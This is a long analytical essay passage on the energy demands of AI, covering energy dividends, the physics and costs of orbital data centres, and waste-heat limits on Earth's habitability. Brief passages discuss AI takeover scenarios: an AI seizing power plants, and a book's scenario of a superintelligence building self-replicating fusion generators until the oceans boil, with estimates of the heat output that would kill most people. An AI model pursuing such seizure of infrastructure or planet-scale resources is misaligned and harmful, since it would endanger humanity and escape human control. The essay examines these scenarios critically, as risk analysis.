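Unlike horses, people can own sources of energy. Someone whose share of a solar farm yields 20 kWh a day can withstand any rise in the price of electricity, either by using the power or by selling it and buying it back. Higher prices hurt people who buy more energy than they own. Owners of existing power plants already gain from higher prices at their customers' expense. Kay, Reaser and Taylor found that roughly half of the extra money generators receive because of data centres is a transfer to plants whose running costs were already below the market price.

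Most households own very little property of this kind, so income from it would protect them only if ownership were wider or governments shared the proceeds. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. A tax on AI firms' profits or energy use could pay for a similar dividend on a larger scale.

The tax rate needed depends on the total energy supply. Providing 20 kWh a day to 8.2 billion people takes an average of 6.8 × 10^12 W, about 36 per cent of all the energy humanity uses now. A Type I civilisation, with 10^16 W, could provide the same amount with less than a tenth of one per cent of its supply. Growth in supply therefore greatly reduces the share needed to support people, even if their work becomes worthless, provided that the growth leaves the Earth habitable.

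Cash payments may not protect people enough if AI firms' bids rise faster than the payments. Governments could instead reserve a fixed quantity of electricity, farmland and water for people and forbid anyone to outbid them for it. Society would lose whatever the AI firms would have produced with these resources, and the firms would have a growing incentive to lobby against the rule. Ohio's charges and the White House pledge are much weaker because they divide up costs without reserving any energy. All of these protections also need a government able to enforce them, and an AI system that could seize power plants could take the electricity without bidding for it.

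## Data centres in orbit and the problem of cooling them

A data centre in orbit would run on its own solar panels and draw nothing from the grids that supply households. It would get stronger and steadier sunlight than any site on the ground. But with no air or water to carry away heat, it would need large radiators.

### Plans and first satellites

On 30 January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), they would fly 500 to 2,000 km above the Earth. They would exchange data by laser with one another and with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would pass it to the ground. Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to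 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports that the US government authorised the plan on 25 November. SpaceX may never launch that many, and it asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for deploying satellites.

SpaceX calls the satellites Starmind. On 1 December the chip designer Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

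Google announced its own plan, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. It wants to fly satellites carrying its AI chips in tight formation, about a kilometre or less apart. A year later it booked a launch for Suncatcher satellites on New Glenn, the heavy rocket made by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). The start-up Starcloud, which raised $250 million in August 2026, would instead dock computing modules of about 40 MW each to one large structure (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

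The computing hardware in orbit is still tiny. Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. Both examples come from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

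SpaceX's application describes the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". If each of the million satellites supplied 100 kW, together they would supply 10^11 W. A Type II civilisation uses a million billion times as much power. Adding the constellation's output to humanity's present power use would raise humanity's Kardashev index by 0.0002.

### Panels and radiators for one gigawatt

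Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 W per square metre. Panels that convert 25 per cent of it yield 340 W per square metre, so generating a gigawatt (10^9 W) requires 2.9 square kilometres of panels. That is about 1,100 times the area of the International Space Station's solar arrays, which *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) puts at 2,672 square metres.

This calculation assumes constant sunlight. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit passes through the Earth's shadow about every hour and a half. According to *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026), its panels must supply about 1.6 times the load while in sunlight to charge batteries for the dark part of the orbit. Google and others have therefore chosen a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and is almost always in sunlight. Forethought estimates that a panel there produces three to five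 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

The chips turn the whole gigawatt into heat. A flat radiator sheds heat from both faces, so by the Stefan–Boltzmann law a panel with emissivity ε (the fraction of a perfect black surface's radiation that it emits) gives off

2εσT^4 = 2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 300^4 ≈ 830 W per square metre

at 300 K. A gigawatt therefore needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, less than half the area of the solar panels.

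The radiator also absorbs some heat. White paint that reflects 91 per cent of sunlight absorbs about 120 W per square metre when it faces the Sun, and sunlight reflected by the Earth and infrared emitted by it add about 60 W. This raises the required area to 1.6 square kilometres. Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun avoids most of the increase, reducing the area to about 1.3 square kilometres.

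Forethought's formula slightly understates the absorbed heat. It assumes that the paint reflects the Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well must also absorb it well. Correcting this lowers Forethought's figure for a radiator at 20 °C from 633 to about 585 W per square metre, so the radiator must be about 8 per cent larger.

### Hotter radiators

Raising the temperature shrinks the radiator quickly. These figures again ignore absorbed heat.

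| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 1.21 km² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1,070 W | 0.93 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 0.65 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W | 0.38 km² |

The chips limit how far down this table engineers can go. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so a chip must be hotter than its coolant, and the coolant must be hotter than the radiator. Modern AI chips slow themselves down at about 83 to 85 °C. Forethought says the coolant usually has to be 15 to 25 °C below the chip, and that its practical maximum is 40 to 60 °C.

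A heat pump could get around this by using extra energy to move heat from cool chips to a hot radiator. With coolant at 330 K and a radiator at 400 K, even a perfect heat pump needs an extra 0.21 GW of electricity for each gigawatt of heat it moves, and the radiator must shed that too. The radiator shrinks by 0.36 square kilometres, but the solar panels grow by 0.62. At typical weights of 5 kg per square metre for radiators and 3 kg for panels, the smaller radiator saves roughly 1,800 tonnes and the larger panels add about the same. A real heat pump would do worse. Forethought also concludes that using heat pumps is not worthwhile.

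*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes removing the separate radiator and spreading the chips across the solar panels. Each panel would then radiate all the energy it absorbed from sunlight, including the part used to power the chips. A panel that absorbs sunlight as well as it emits infrared, and radiates from both faces, settles at about 331 K (58 °C), or slightly more with heat from the Earth. Chips can run somewhat hotter than that, but designers have to spread them thinly enough to avoid hot spots.

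### Mass per kilowatt

A gigawatt data centre in orbit is therefore physically possible, and the dispute is mostly about cost. Rocket operators charge by weight, so the cost depends first on how many kilograms a satellite needs for each kilowatt that reaches its chips.

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that a one-megawatt satellite would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiator. That is about twice the area per watt of the simple calculation above. He adds 25 per cent to the power for pumps, steering and other equipment, and enlarges the panels to allow for wiring losses and ageing. His radiator is hotter, at 350 K, but he counts radiation from only one face.

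| Part | Mass per kilowatt of computing |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | 16.9 kg |
| Radiators | 12.5 kg |
| Structure, engines, shielding, chip housing and the rest | 5–30 kg |
| Total | 34–59 kg |

At 40 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 40,000 tonnes, nearly a hundred times as much as the International Space Station.

Turyshev's radiator temperature is optimistic, since 350 K is only 6 to 8 °C below the temperature at which chips slow down. At 320 K, his formula gives a radiator area of 4,100 square metres, which adds 8 kg per kilowatt. Using both faces of the panel would roughly offset this.

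Forethought expects much lighter radiators. It estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 to 360 W of heat per kilogram, compared with 100 in Turyshev's calculation. The space station's radiators, which date from the 1990s and run much colder, shed about 13. NASA has tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such a radiator at close to the required size.

Even so, the two analyses roughly agree on total mass. In one Forethought scenario, 1,095 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket carry 4 GW of computing into orbit. At 150 tonnes a launch, that is 41 kg per kilowatt, well within Turyshev's range.

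### Cost per kilogram

Turyshev compares this mass with what a data centre's buildings, power supply and cooling cost on the ground, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the chips. An orbital data centre can compete only if

(launch cost + construction cost per kg) × (kg per kW) ≤ ground cost per kW.

At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers that limit by $25 per kilogram. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 currently costs about $3,360 per kilogram (Tomaswick, 2026, *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*).

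Forethought instead bases its costs on Starship and on how many times SpaceX can reuse each vehicle. If a booster and an upper stage each fly ten times, Forethought estimates that a flight costs $14 million, with $9 million for wear on the vehicle and $5 million for operations. At 150 tonnes per flight, that is $93 per kilogram. With 25 flights each, it falls to about $51. When Forethought wrote, Starship had flown eleven times, and SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never recovered an upper stage for reuse.

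Its estimates for one gigawatt over five years include $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case.

| Data centre | Total cost | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
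| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Forethought's figure for a grid-connected data centre is $12,000 per kilowatt. Putting that into Turyshev's inequality, at 40 kg per kilowatt, gives a limit of $300 per kilogram for launch and construction together. Turyshev and Forethought agree closely on what orbit would have to cost, but differ on how near that cost is. Turyshev measures the gap between that cost and today's Falcon 9 price and makes no forecast, while Forethought assumes that a fully reusable Starship will close the gap within three to five years.

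Forethought also has to assume very cheap satellites. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the $9.4 billion in its middle scenario comes to $235 per kilogram. Launch accounts for $100 of that, which leaves less than $135 to build a spacecraft with engines, lasers and pumps. A reader commenting on the analysis in *Will we really put data centers in space* raised a similar doubt about the budget for satellite hardware, and also argued that Forethought favours orbit by assuming that computing hardware has the same working life there as on the ground. Owners on the ground can keep using old chips for as long as they are profitable, but chips in orbit are lost with the satellite.

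In that middle scenario, cooling could also make orbit more expensive than the grid again. If engineers cannot improve on the space station's radiator design, Forethought estimates that the extra mass would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt.

### Failed chips and radiation

On the ground, technicians replace a failed chip and keep using the power supply and cooling around it. Forethought assumes that nobody will repair satellites in orbit. It applies the failure rate of a large Meta cluster on the ground, 9 per cent a year, so a satellite would lose 38 per cent of its chips in five years. To account for the lost chips, Forethought adds 38 per cent to the cost of everything except chips.

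Turyshev averages the losses over the satellite's life instead. If a fraction λ of the fleet fails each year for T years, each unit of computing costs more by a factor of

λT/(1 − e^(−λT)).

Turyshev's factor is 1.27 if 10 per cent of satellites fail each year for five years, and 1.58 if 20 per cent fail. At Forethought's failure rate it is 1.25, so Forethought's 38 per cent is a larger penalty than Turyshev's method would produce. But Turyshev also accounts for improving chips on the ground. If the best new chips deliver about 20 per cent more computing per watt each year, while 10 per cent of satellites fail, the factor rises to 1.93.

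Robots might eventually repair satellites in orbit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) finds that maintenance could make a satellite last longer but would not reduce its required mass or radiator area.

Radiation slowly damages chips and flips bits in their memory. The two analyses give very different doses for similar orbits, mainly because they assume different shielding. Turyshev allows for a few millimetres of aluminium and estimates about 5,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. Forethought uses Google's estimate for 10 millimetres, about 750 rad. When Google irradiated one of its AI chips, the memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, although the chip survived 15,000. With the thinner shield, these irregularities could begin after about two years. Thicker shielding is cheap compared with the chips. Forethought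 estimates that launching a 20-millimetre shell would cost about $200,000, for a satellite carrying $9 million of chips.

Error-correcting codes can repair almost all flipped bits. Forethought estimates that each chip would suffer an uncorrectable error only once every 10 to 100 years, but warns that this figure rests on a few small tests.

### Sending data

A laser link can carry 200 gigabits per second from orbit to the ground, but only when a ground station is in view and the sky is clear. Turyshev assumes that a satellite can see a station 20 per cent of the time, that the link loses 30 per cent of its capacity to overheads, and that at least one of four stations has clear sky 94 per cent of the time. The average is then

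200 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.94 ≈ 26 gigabits per second.

For a one-megawatt satellite running at 80 per cent of capacity, this allows 14.8 gigabytes of data for each kilowatt-hour of computing.

Turyshev concludes that services tied closely to users or storage on the ground are poor candidates for orbit. Forethought thinks inference, the everyday work of answering users' requests, is a good candidate because each request is independent and the signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach low orbit. Turyshev's limit on data transfer supports Forethought's view for text answers. If an answer uses one watt-hour and moves 100 kilobytes, a thousand answers use one kilowatt-hour and move 0.1 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of what the link can carry. Video needs far more data. Users also cannot wait for a ground station to come into view, so the satellites would have to relay answers to one another,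 as SpaceX plans.

They also disagree about training AI models. Turyshev considers long training runs suitable for orbit if the operator loads the data in advance, since little then has to pass between orbit and the ground. Forethought looks instead at the links between satellites, because the thousands of chips in a large training run have to share their results at every step. Today's commercial links carry only 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 by flying its satellites close together, and Starcloud would avoid the problem by physically connecting its modules. Until one of these designs works, Forethought expects orbital data centres to do mostly inference.

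### Orbital crowding

SpaceX's million satellites would be about 50 times the number now in orbit, by Forethought's count. Many would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, which include the dawn–dusk orbit and already contain a lot of debris.

Debris has not caused a confirmed failure of a Starlink satellite in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation, but each satellite manoeuvres 35 to 40 times a year to avoid possible collisions. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre every second, and each would probably have to manoeuvre more often as the orbits filled. A mistake could start a chain of collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, that makes some orbits unusable for decades. Forethought doubts that crowding will stop orbital data centres, but thinks they will need better traffic control and eventually some way to remove debris.

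Old satellites also leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere when they burn up. A 100 GW fleet would deposit 30 to 70 times as much as the large communications constellations currently planned, and researchers do not yet know how much this would harm the ozone layer.

### Relief for the ground

Putting data centres in orbit would free electricity for households only if companies built fewer on the ground as a result. This is likely if chips are scarce, as Forethought expects, because each chip sent to orbit then leaves one fewer for data centres on the ground. If chips are plentiful, companies may build as many data centres on the ground as the grid allows and put more in orbit.

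How much of the growth in data centres' demand could be met in orbit depends on the number of launches. US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about 0.5 GW of computing. The IEA expects data centres' average demand to grow by about 10 GW a year until 2030, so these launches could meet only about 5 per cent of the growth. Meeting all of it would require about 2,800 launches a year, nearly eight a day, and more once the first satellites wore out after about five years.

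In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX puts about 4 GW into orbit in 2031, while in its fast scenario up to 100 GW is running by the end of 2030. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could take much of the new capacity in the following decade.

Launches use energy from the ground. A Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane, which holds roughly 5 × 10^13 J. If it carries satellites with 3.75 MW of computing, they take about five months to generate the same amount of energy as electricity. This estimate excludes the energy used to make the satellites, but it suggests that launching them would not cancel the benefit. At 2,800 launches a year, the rockets would burn about a thousandth of the world's natural gas.

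Over the next decade or so, data centres in orbit could ease shortages in crowded places such as northern Virginia, where grid limits and local opposition delay construction. They would do little for the world's total supply of energy or land, because data centres use only a small share of either.

The benefit of putting data centres in orbit would be larger if AI came to use many times more power than humanity does now, because most of the heat would go into space instead of warming the Earth's surface. In low orbit, about a quarter of the radiators' heat would still fall on the Earth in the geometry Forethought uses, because the Earth fills so much of the view from there.

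## Waste heat and the limit on energy use at the Earth's surface

Heat released on the ground can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation, and the planet has to get warmer to radiate more. This warming is tiny so far. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 W, which averages about 0.04 W per square metre over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, while the Earth absorbs about 240 W per square metre of sunlight. Burning fuel warms the planet far more through the carbon dioxide it emits than through the heat it releases. A fusion reactor would emit no carbon dioxide but would still release heat. The power used on a planet therefore has to stay below some limit for the planet to remain habitable, even if the source emits no carbon dioxide.

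The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing, the heat it released would eventually change the climate. In 1975 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner counted waste heat among the limits to growth on Earth. A fuller treatment by Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, published in *Astrobiology* in 2025, examines how long a planet can stay habitable while its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing.

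### The planetary heat balance

The argument is based on the balance between the heat entering and leaving a planet. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries S = 1,361 W per square metre. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πR^2, where R is its radius, but its surface area is 4πR^2, so the average over the surface is S/4, or 340 W per square metre. The Earth reflects a fraction a of this (its albedo, about 0.3) and absorbs the other 240 W per square metre.

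At a steady temperature, the Earth radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Its surface averages T_0 = 288 K (15 °C) and emits σT_0^4 = 390 W per square metre, but greenhouse gases and clouds reduce the amount that reaches space to 240 W per square metre. The factor ε = 240/390 = 0.61 accounts for this reduction.

Now suppose people also release a power P from a source other than current sunlight, such as uranium, coal or fusion fuel. The balance becomes

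S(1 − a)/4 + P/(4πR^2) = εσT^4.

Subtracting today's balance, in which P is negligible, leaves

P/(4πR^2) = 240 × [(T/T_0)^4 − 1] W per square metre.

For 3 K of warming, T/T_0 is 291/288, and its fourth power is 1.042. The added heat is therefore about 10 W per square metre, or 5 × 10^15 W for the whole Earth, which is about 270 times present use. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it takes about ln(P/P_0)/g years to rise from today's power, P_0, to this level, P. At 2 per cent a year this is 5.6/0.02, or about 280 years.

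This simple balance gives the whole planet one temperature, spreads human heat evenly over land and sea, and assumes that the climate adjusts at once. It also underestimates the warming because it keeps the albedo and the greenhouse effect fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and warmer poles have less ice to reflect sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 W per square metre and eventually warms the surface by 3 K. If human heat acts in the same way, 3 K of warming takes about 2 × 10^15 W, which energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would reach in about 230 years.

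### Thresholds and dates

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds, 6 K and 42 K, which correspond to average surface temperatures of 21 °C and 57 °C. The simple balance gives the following powers and dates, starting from present energy use.

| Warming | Added heat per square metre | Total power | K | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | 10 W | 5 × 10^15 W | 0.97 | 560 | 280 |
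| 6 K | 21 W | 1.05 × 10^16 W | 1.00 | 630 | 320 |
| 42 K | 174 W | 9 × 10^16 W | 1.09 | 850 | 420 |

Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows by 1 per cent a year or more, conditions stop being habitable within about 1,000 years after the growth begins. This is consistent with the table.

They also give a ceiling on the Kardashev index, K = 0.85 to 0.9, which is inconsistent with the heat balance. K = 0.9 is 10^15 W, or 2 W per square metre, which by the formula above warms the surface by only 0.6 K. The cause appears to be a mistake in units. The ceiling depends on how much sunlight makes a planet too hot for liquid water, which astronomers usually express as a multiple of the sunlight the Earth receives. *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars* (2013), by Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues, puts this multiple at 1.06. Treating 1.06 as watts per square metre and multiplying by the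 Earth's surface area gives K = 0.87. The correct conversion, to 1,443 W per square metre, gives K = 1.19 and raises the longest lifetime at 1 per cent growth from under 1,000 years to about 1,350. But a ceiling of 1.19 is far too high, since human heat would then be six times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The temperature thresholds are a better guide, and the lower one falls almost exactly at Type I.

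In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Steven Smith of Blue Origin use a harsher threshold, a surface temperature of 100 °C. They calculate that the Earth would reach it in about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, 333 years at 3 per cent and 67 years at 15 per cent. Data centres' energy use has grown by roughly 15 per cent a year recently, but the calculation applies that rate to all human energy use, of which data centres still account for less than 1 per cent. At 15 per cent annual growth, all human energy use would cause 3 K of warming in 37 years, and data centres alone, starting from their present size, would cause the same warming in about 70.

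Waste heat would limit energy use before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10^31 J. At 5 × 10^15 W, the power that causes 3 K of warming, the deuterium would last nearly 100 million years. Their computer simulation uses it up by 2200 because it models the fuel supply but not the waste heat. Fusing that much in under two centuries would release, on average, more than 10,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

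*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a much earlier date, predicting that human heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. Waste heat cannot do this, because even if all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year for 6.5 years, its heat would reach only about 0.1 W per square metre and warm the surface by a few hundredths of a degree. The paper's countdown assumes that the Earth's energy imbalance, the excess of absorbed sunlight over outgoing radiation, stays constant. That imbalance is about 1 W per square metre, and greenhouse gases cause most of it.

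### The runaway greenhouse

The Earth would never settle at the 42 K of warming in the table under 174 W per square metre of human heat, because a hot, wet atmosphere cannot radiate enough heat to balance what the Earth receives. As *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains, infrared light reaches space mainly from the height above which there is too little water vapour to absorb it. In an atmosphere made mostly of steam, the temperature at that height depends only on the physics of condensing water. Heating the surface evaporates more of the ocean and adds steam at the bottom, but the layer that radiates to space does not change, so the surface keeps warming while the Earth loses no more heat than before.

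Published estimates of the most that an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate to space range from 282 to 310 W per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 240 W per square metre, so if the limit is 300, people could add about 60, or 3 × 10^16 W over the whole surface (1.05 on the Kardashev scale). Goldblatt and Watson calculate that beyond the limit, the entire ocean would evaporate and the surface would keep warming until it reached about 1,400 K and began to radiate at shorter wavelengths, which pass through water vapour.

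The same limit applies whether the heat comes from a star or from the planet itself. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026) studies planets whose interiors heat up as their stars' gravity repeatedly flexes them. It adds this heat to the starlight and compares the total with a threshold of 295 W per square metre. Heat from reactors would add to sunlight in the same way.

The threshold for human heat is probably lower than 60 W per square metre. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) gradually increased the sunlight in a three-dimensional climate model. The runaway began when average sunlight reached 375 W per square metre, compared with 341 today. At the Earth's present albedo, the extra 34 W per square metre would add only 24 W per square metre of absorbed heat, equivalent to about 1.2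 × 10^16 W of human power. As the model Earth warmed, it lost ice and its air gained water vapour, so it absorbed a larger share of the sunlight, which supplied part of the extra heat needed for the runaway.

Leconte and colleagues also found that dry air sinking over the subtropics delays the runaway, because these regions radiate more heat than a steamy atmosphere could. Simpler models leave out this effect because they treat the whole atmosphere as saturated. Clouds had the opposite effect, rising higher as the planet warmed and trapping more heat. The conversion from extra sunlight to human waste heat is approximate, since reactors would also release heat at night and at the poles, but it puts the start of a runaway between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^16 W.

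### Solar power on the ground

Solar panels heat the planet less than reactors do because most of the energy they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for computing on these grounds. That is nearly right, but panels are often darker than the surface they cover, so they absorb some sunlight that it would have reflected.

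If a desert receives an average of 250 W of sunlight per square metre and reflects 35 per cent of it, a solar panel that reflects 10 per cent absorbs 62.5 W per square metre more than the sand. At 20 per cent efficiency the panel delivers 50 W per square metre, so each watt of electricity adds 1.25 W of heat to the Earth. On grassland that reflects 20 per cent, each watt adds 0.5 W, and on a roof as dark as the panel it adds nothing. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 W for every watt it delivers.

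Solar power on Earth is also limited, because the Earth intercepts only 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight. A civilisation that captured all of it would reach K = 1.12 and would need collectors in space to go higher. It could not live at that level, because the Earth would have to stop reflecting sunlight and would absorb 340 W per square metre instead of 240. Kane and Miles note that this exceeds their runaway threshold, and that the Earth stays below the threshold only because it reflects some sunlight.

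A civilisation that used only the sunlight the Earth now absorbs could have up to 1.2 × 10^17 W (K = 1.11) without changing the average temperature. Reaching that figure would take perfect collectors over the whole planet, which would leave no light for plants. Solar power thus raises the limit set by heat about tenfold, but people would run short of farmland and wild land long before they reached the higher limit.

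### Whether energy use will keep growing

The dates above are all based on the assumption that energy use grows by a constant percentage each year. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tested that assumption on world energy figures for 1965 to 2024. Kardashev's 1 per cent a year fits them badly. Growth of 2.01 per cent a year and a linear increase of 2.44 × 10^11 W a year each account for 98.7 per cent of the variation, and Gurovich's statistical comparison does not distinguish between them.

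Along the straight line, 3 K of warming is about 21,000 years away, compared with 280 years under the alternative.

The data do not establish Gurovich's conclusion that energy growth has been slower than exponential, because a straight line and an exponential curve fit them equally well. The paper also argues from the fact that energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, and that good and bad years cluster together. This is evidence against growth at a constant rate, but growth can still compound on average, as a savings account does when its interest rate varies. The straight line also fits badly outside the years it was fitted to. Extended backwards, it implies zero energy use in the early 1940s, when the world was burning large amounts of coal.

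Gurovich rules out long-run exponential growth in energy use partly because Balbi and Lingam found that the heat would make the planet uninhabitable. That result is a reason to expect growth to stop, but it cannot also be evidence that the heat limit is irrelevant. A more useful objection is that sixty years of data are a poor guide to the next three hundred, since population may level off and rich countries can grow richer without using much more energy. Gurovich also accepts that a new technology could restore exponential growth, and factories that build more factories without human workers might make energy use grow much faster than 2 per cent a year.

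### Ways round the limit

Greater efficiency would let people do more with the same amount of heat. Zhu and Zhu suggest in an earlier essay that AI could even reduce the total heat. In shipping, for example, they expect planning better routes to use far less energy than it would save in fuel. But they expect growing demand to use up the savings eventually. If output grows by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain in efficiency postpones the heat limit by about 350 years.

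People could also reflect more sunlight. Offsetting 10 W per square metre of human heat would mean raising the Earth's albedo from 0.30 to 0.33, so that the Earth absorbed about 4 per cent less sunlight. Each further watt of industrial heat would require reflecting another watt of sunlight, so industry would compete directly with plants. The shade would also have to last as long as the industry, because if it failed while the reactors kept running, the full warming would follow. Goldblatt and Watson, writing about how distant descendants might cope with a brightening Sun, judge that reflective particles in the stratosphere fall out too soon and that even sunshades in space might need too much maintenance.

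Even blocking all sunlight and removing all greenhouse gases would not raise the limit very far. A surface at 288 K would then radiate 390 W per square metre to space, or 2 × 10^17 W for the whole Earth (K = 1.13). Releasing more heat than that without warming the surface would require hotter radiators that either radiate through the atmosphere or sit above it.

The remaining way around this limit is to move industry off the planet. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes this for AI data centres, and Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if demand from AI keeps growing. Collecting energy in space avoids the limit only if the energy is also used there, because power beamed to the ground becomes heat at the surface. Very large collectors could also warm the Earth with the infrared they emit.

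### Boiling the oceans

An AI that did not need a habitable Earth could ignore the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* describes the oceans as "waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant for computation". A review in The Spectator recounts the book's scenario, in which an AI called Sable makes small fusion generators that copy themselves every hour, and the planet heats up until the oceans boil.

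Boiling away the oceans would take about 3.7 × 10^27 J. They hold about 1.4 × 10^21 kg of water, at an average of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of it to 100 °C takes roughly 0.4 million joules, and turning it to steam takes another 2.26 million.

| Source of heat | Power | Time to supply 3.7 × 10^27 J |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use in 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 W | 6 million years |
| A little over half the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 10^17 W | 1,200 years |
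| Fusion at about 600,000 times present energy use | 1.2 × 10^19 W | 10 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 10 seconds |

These times assume that all the heat stays in the water. At today's power use, the heat would radiate into space and the oceans would hardly warm. At 10^17 W, a steamy atmosphere would let some of the heat escape. Allowing for that loss and for present sunlight, boiling would take closer to 1,700 years.

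As the ocean evaporated, the steam would raise the air pressure and therefore the boiling point. Goldblatt and Watson point out that some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 647 K (374 °C). The higher boiling point would change the total energy needed only slightly, because hotter water under pressure takes less energy to turn into steam.

An AI limited to the sunlight falling on the Earth could therefore not boil the oceans quickly. The deuterium in seawater holds enough fusion energy to boil them about 4,000 times over, but an AI would need generators with hundreds of thousands of times humanity's present power to do it quickly. Whether any AI could build them is an engineering guess.

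The idea of using the oceans as coolant is less convincing. A data centre can cool itself by evaporating water because the vapour carries the heat away, and the heat later radiates into space. Steam from boiling oceans would stay on the planet, so boiling them would only store heat, and once the store was full the Earth would again have to radiate heat as fast as it was produced. The chips would also have to work in surroundings at hundreds of degrees, far hotter than today's chips can stand. A radiator in orbit at 400 K sheds more than eight times as much heat per square metre of panel as a steamy Earth does per square metre of ground. An AI in a hurry might still use the oceans before it had built much in space. *If Anyone Builds It* gives that reason, saying that sparing the Earth would slow the AI down.

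### The power that would kill people

People would die long before the water boiled. A resting human body produces about 100 W of heat, which it must lose to the surrounding air. In hot weather it does this by evaporating sweat, but that doesn't cool the body enough when the air is too hot and humid. The usual measure of combined heat and humidity is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty to drink overheats within hours.

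Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7 K of global warming, and that the places where most people now live would pass it at times at 11 to 12 K. The simple heat balance implies that 12 K of warming would take 2 × 10^16 W of waste heat. Including the effects of extra water vapour and lost ice, as in the estimate for carbon dioxide, lowers this to about 8 × 10^15 W, or some 400 times present energy use. The land and the upper ocean would do most of their warming within decades, though the deep ocean would take centuries to warm fully.

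Air conditioning could keep some people alive indoors, but it would add to the heat outside and would not protect crops or livestock. Harvests would probably fail over large areas with less than 12 K of warming. An AI that released around 10^16 W at the Earth's surface could therefore kill most of humanity without intending to. This is about a thousandth of the power needed to boil the oceans in ten years.

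## Self-replicating industry and how fast it could use up the Earth's limits

By the heat balance in the previous section, warming the Earth by 3 K takes about 5 × 10^15 W, some 260 times humanity's present energy use of 1.9 × 10^13 W. Energy use would reach that level after about eight doublings (2^8 = 256), or about eight years if it doubled every year.

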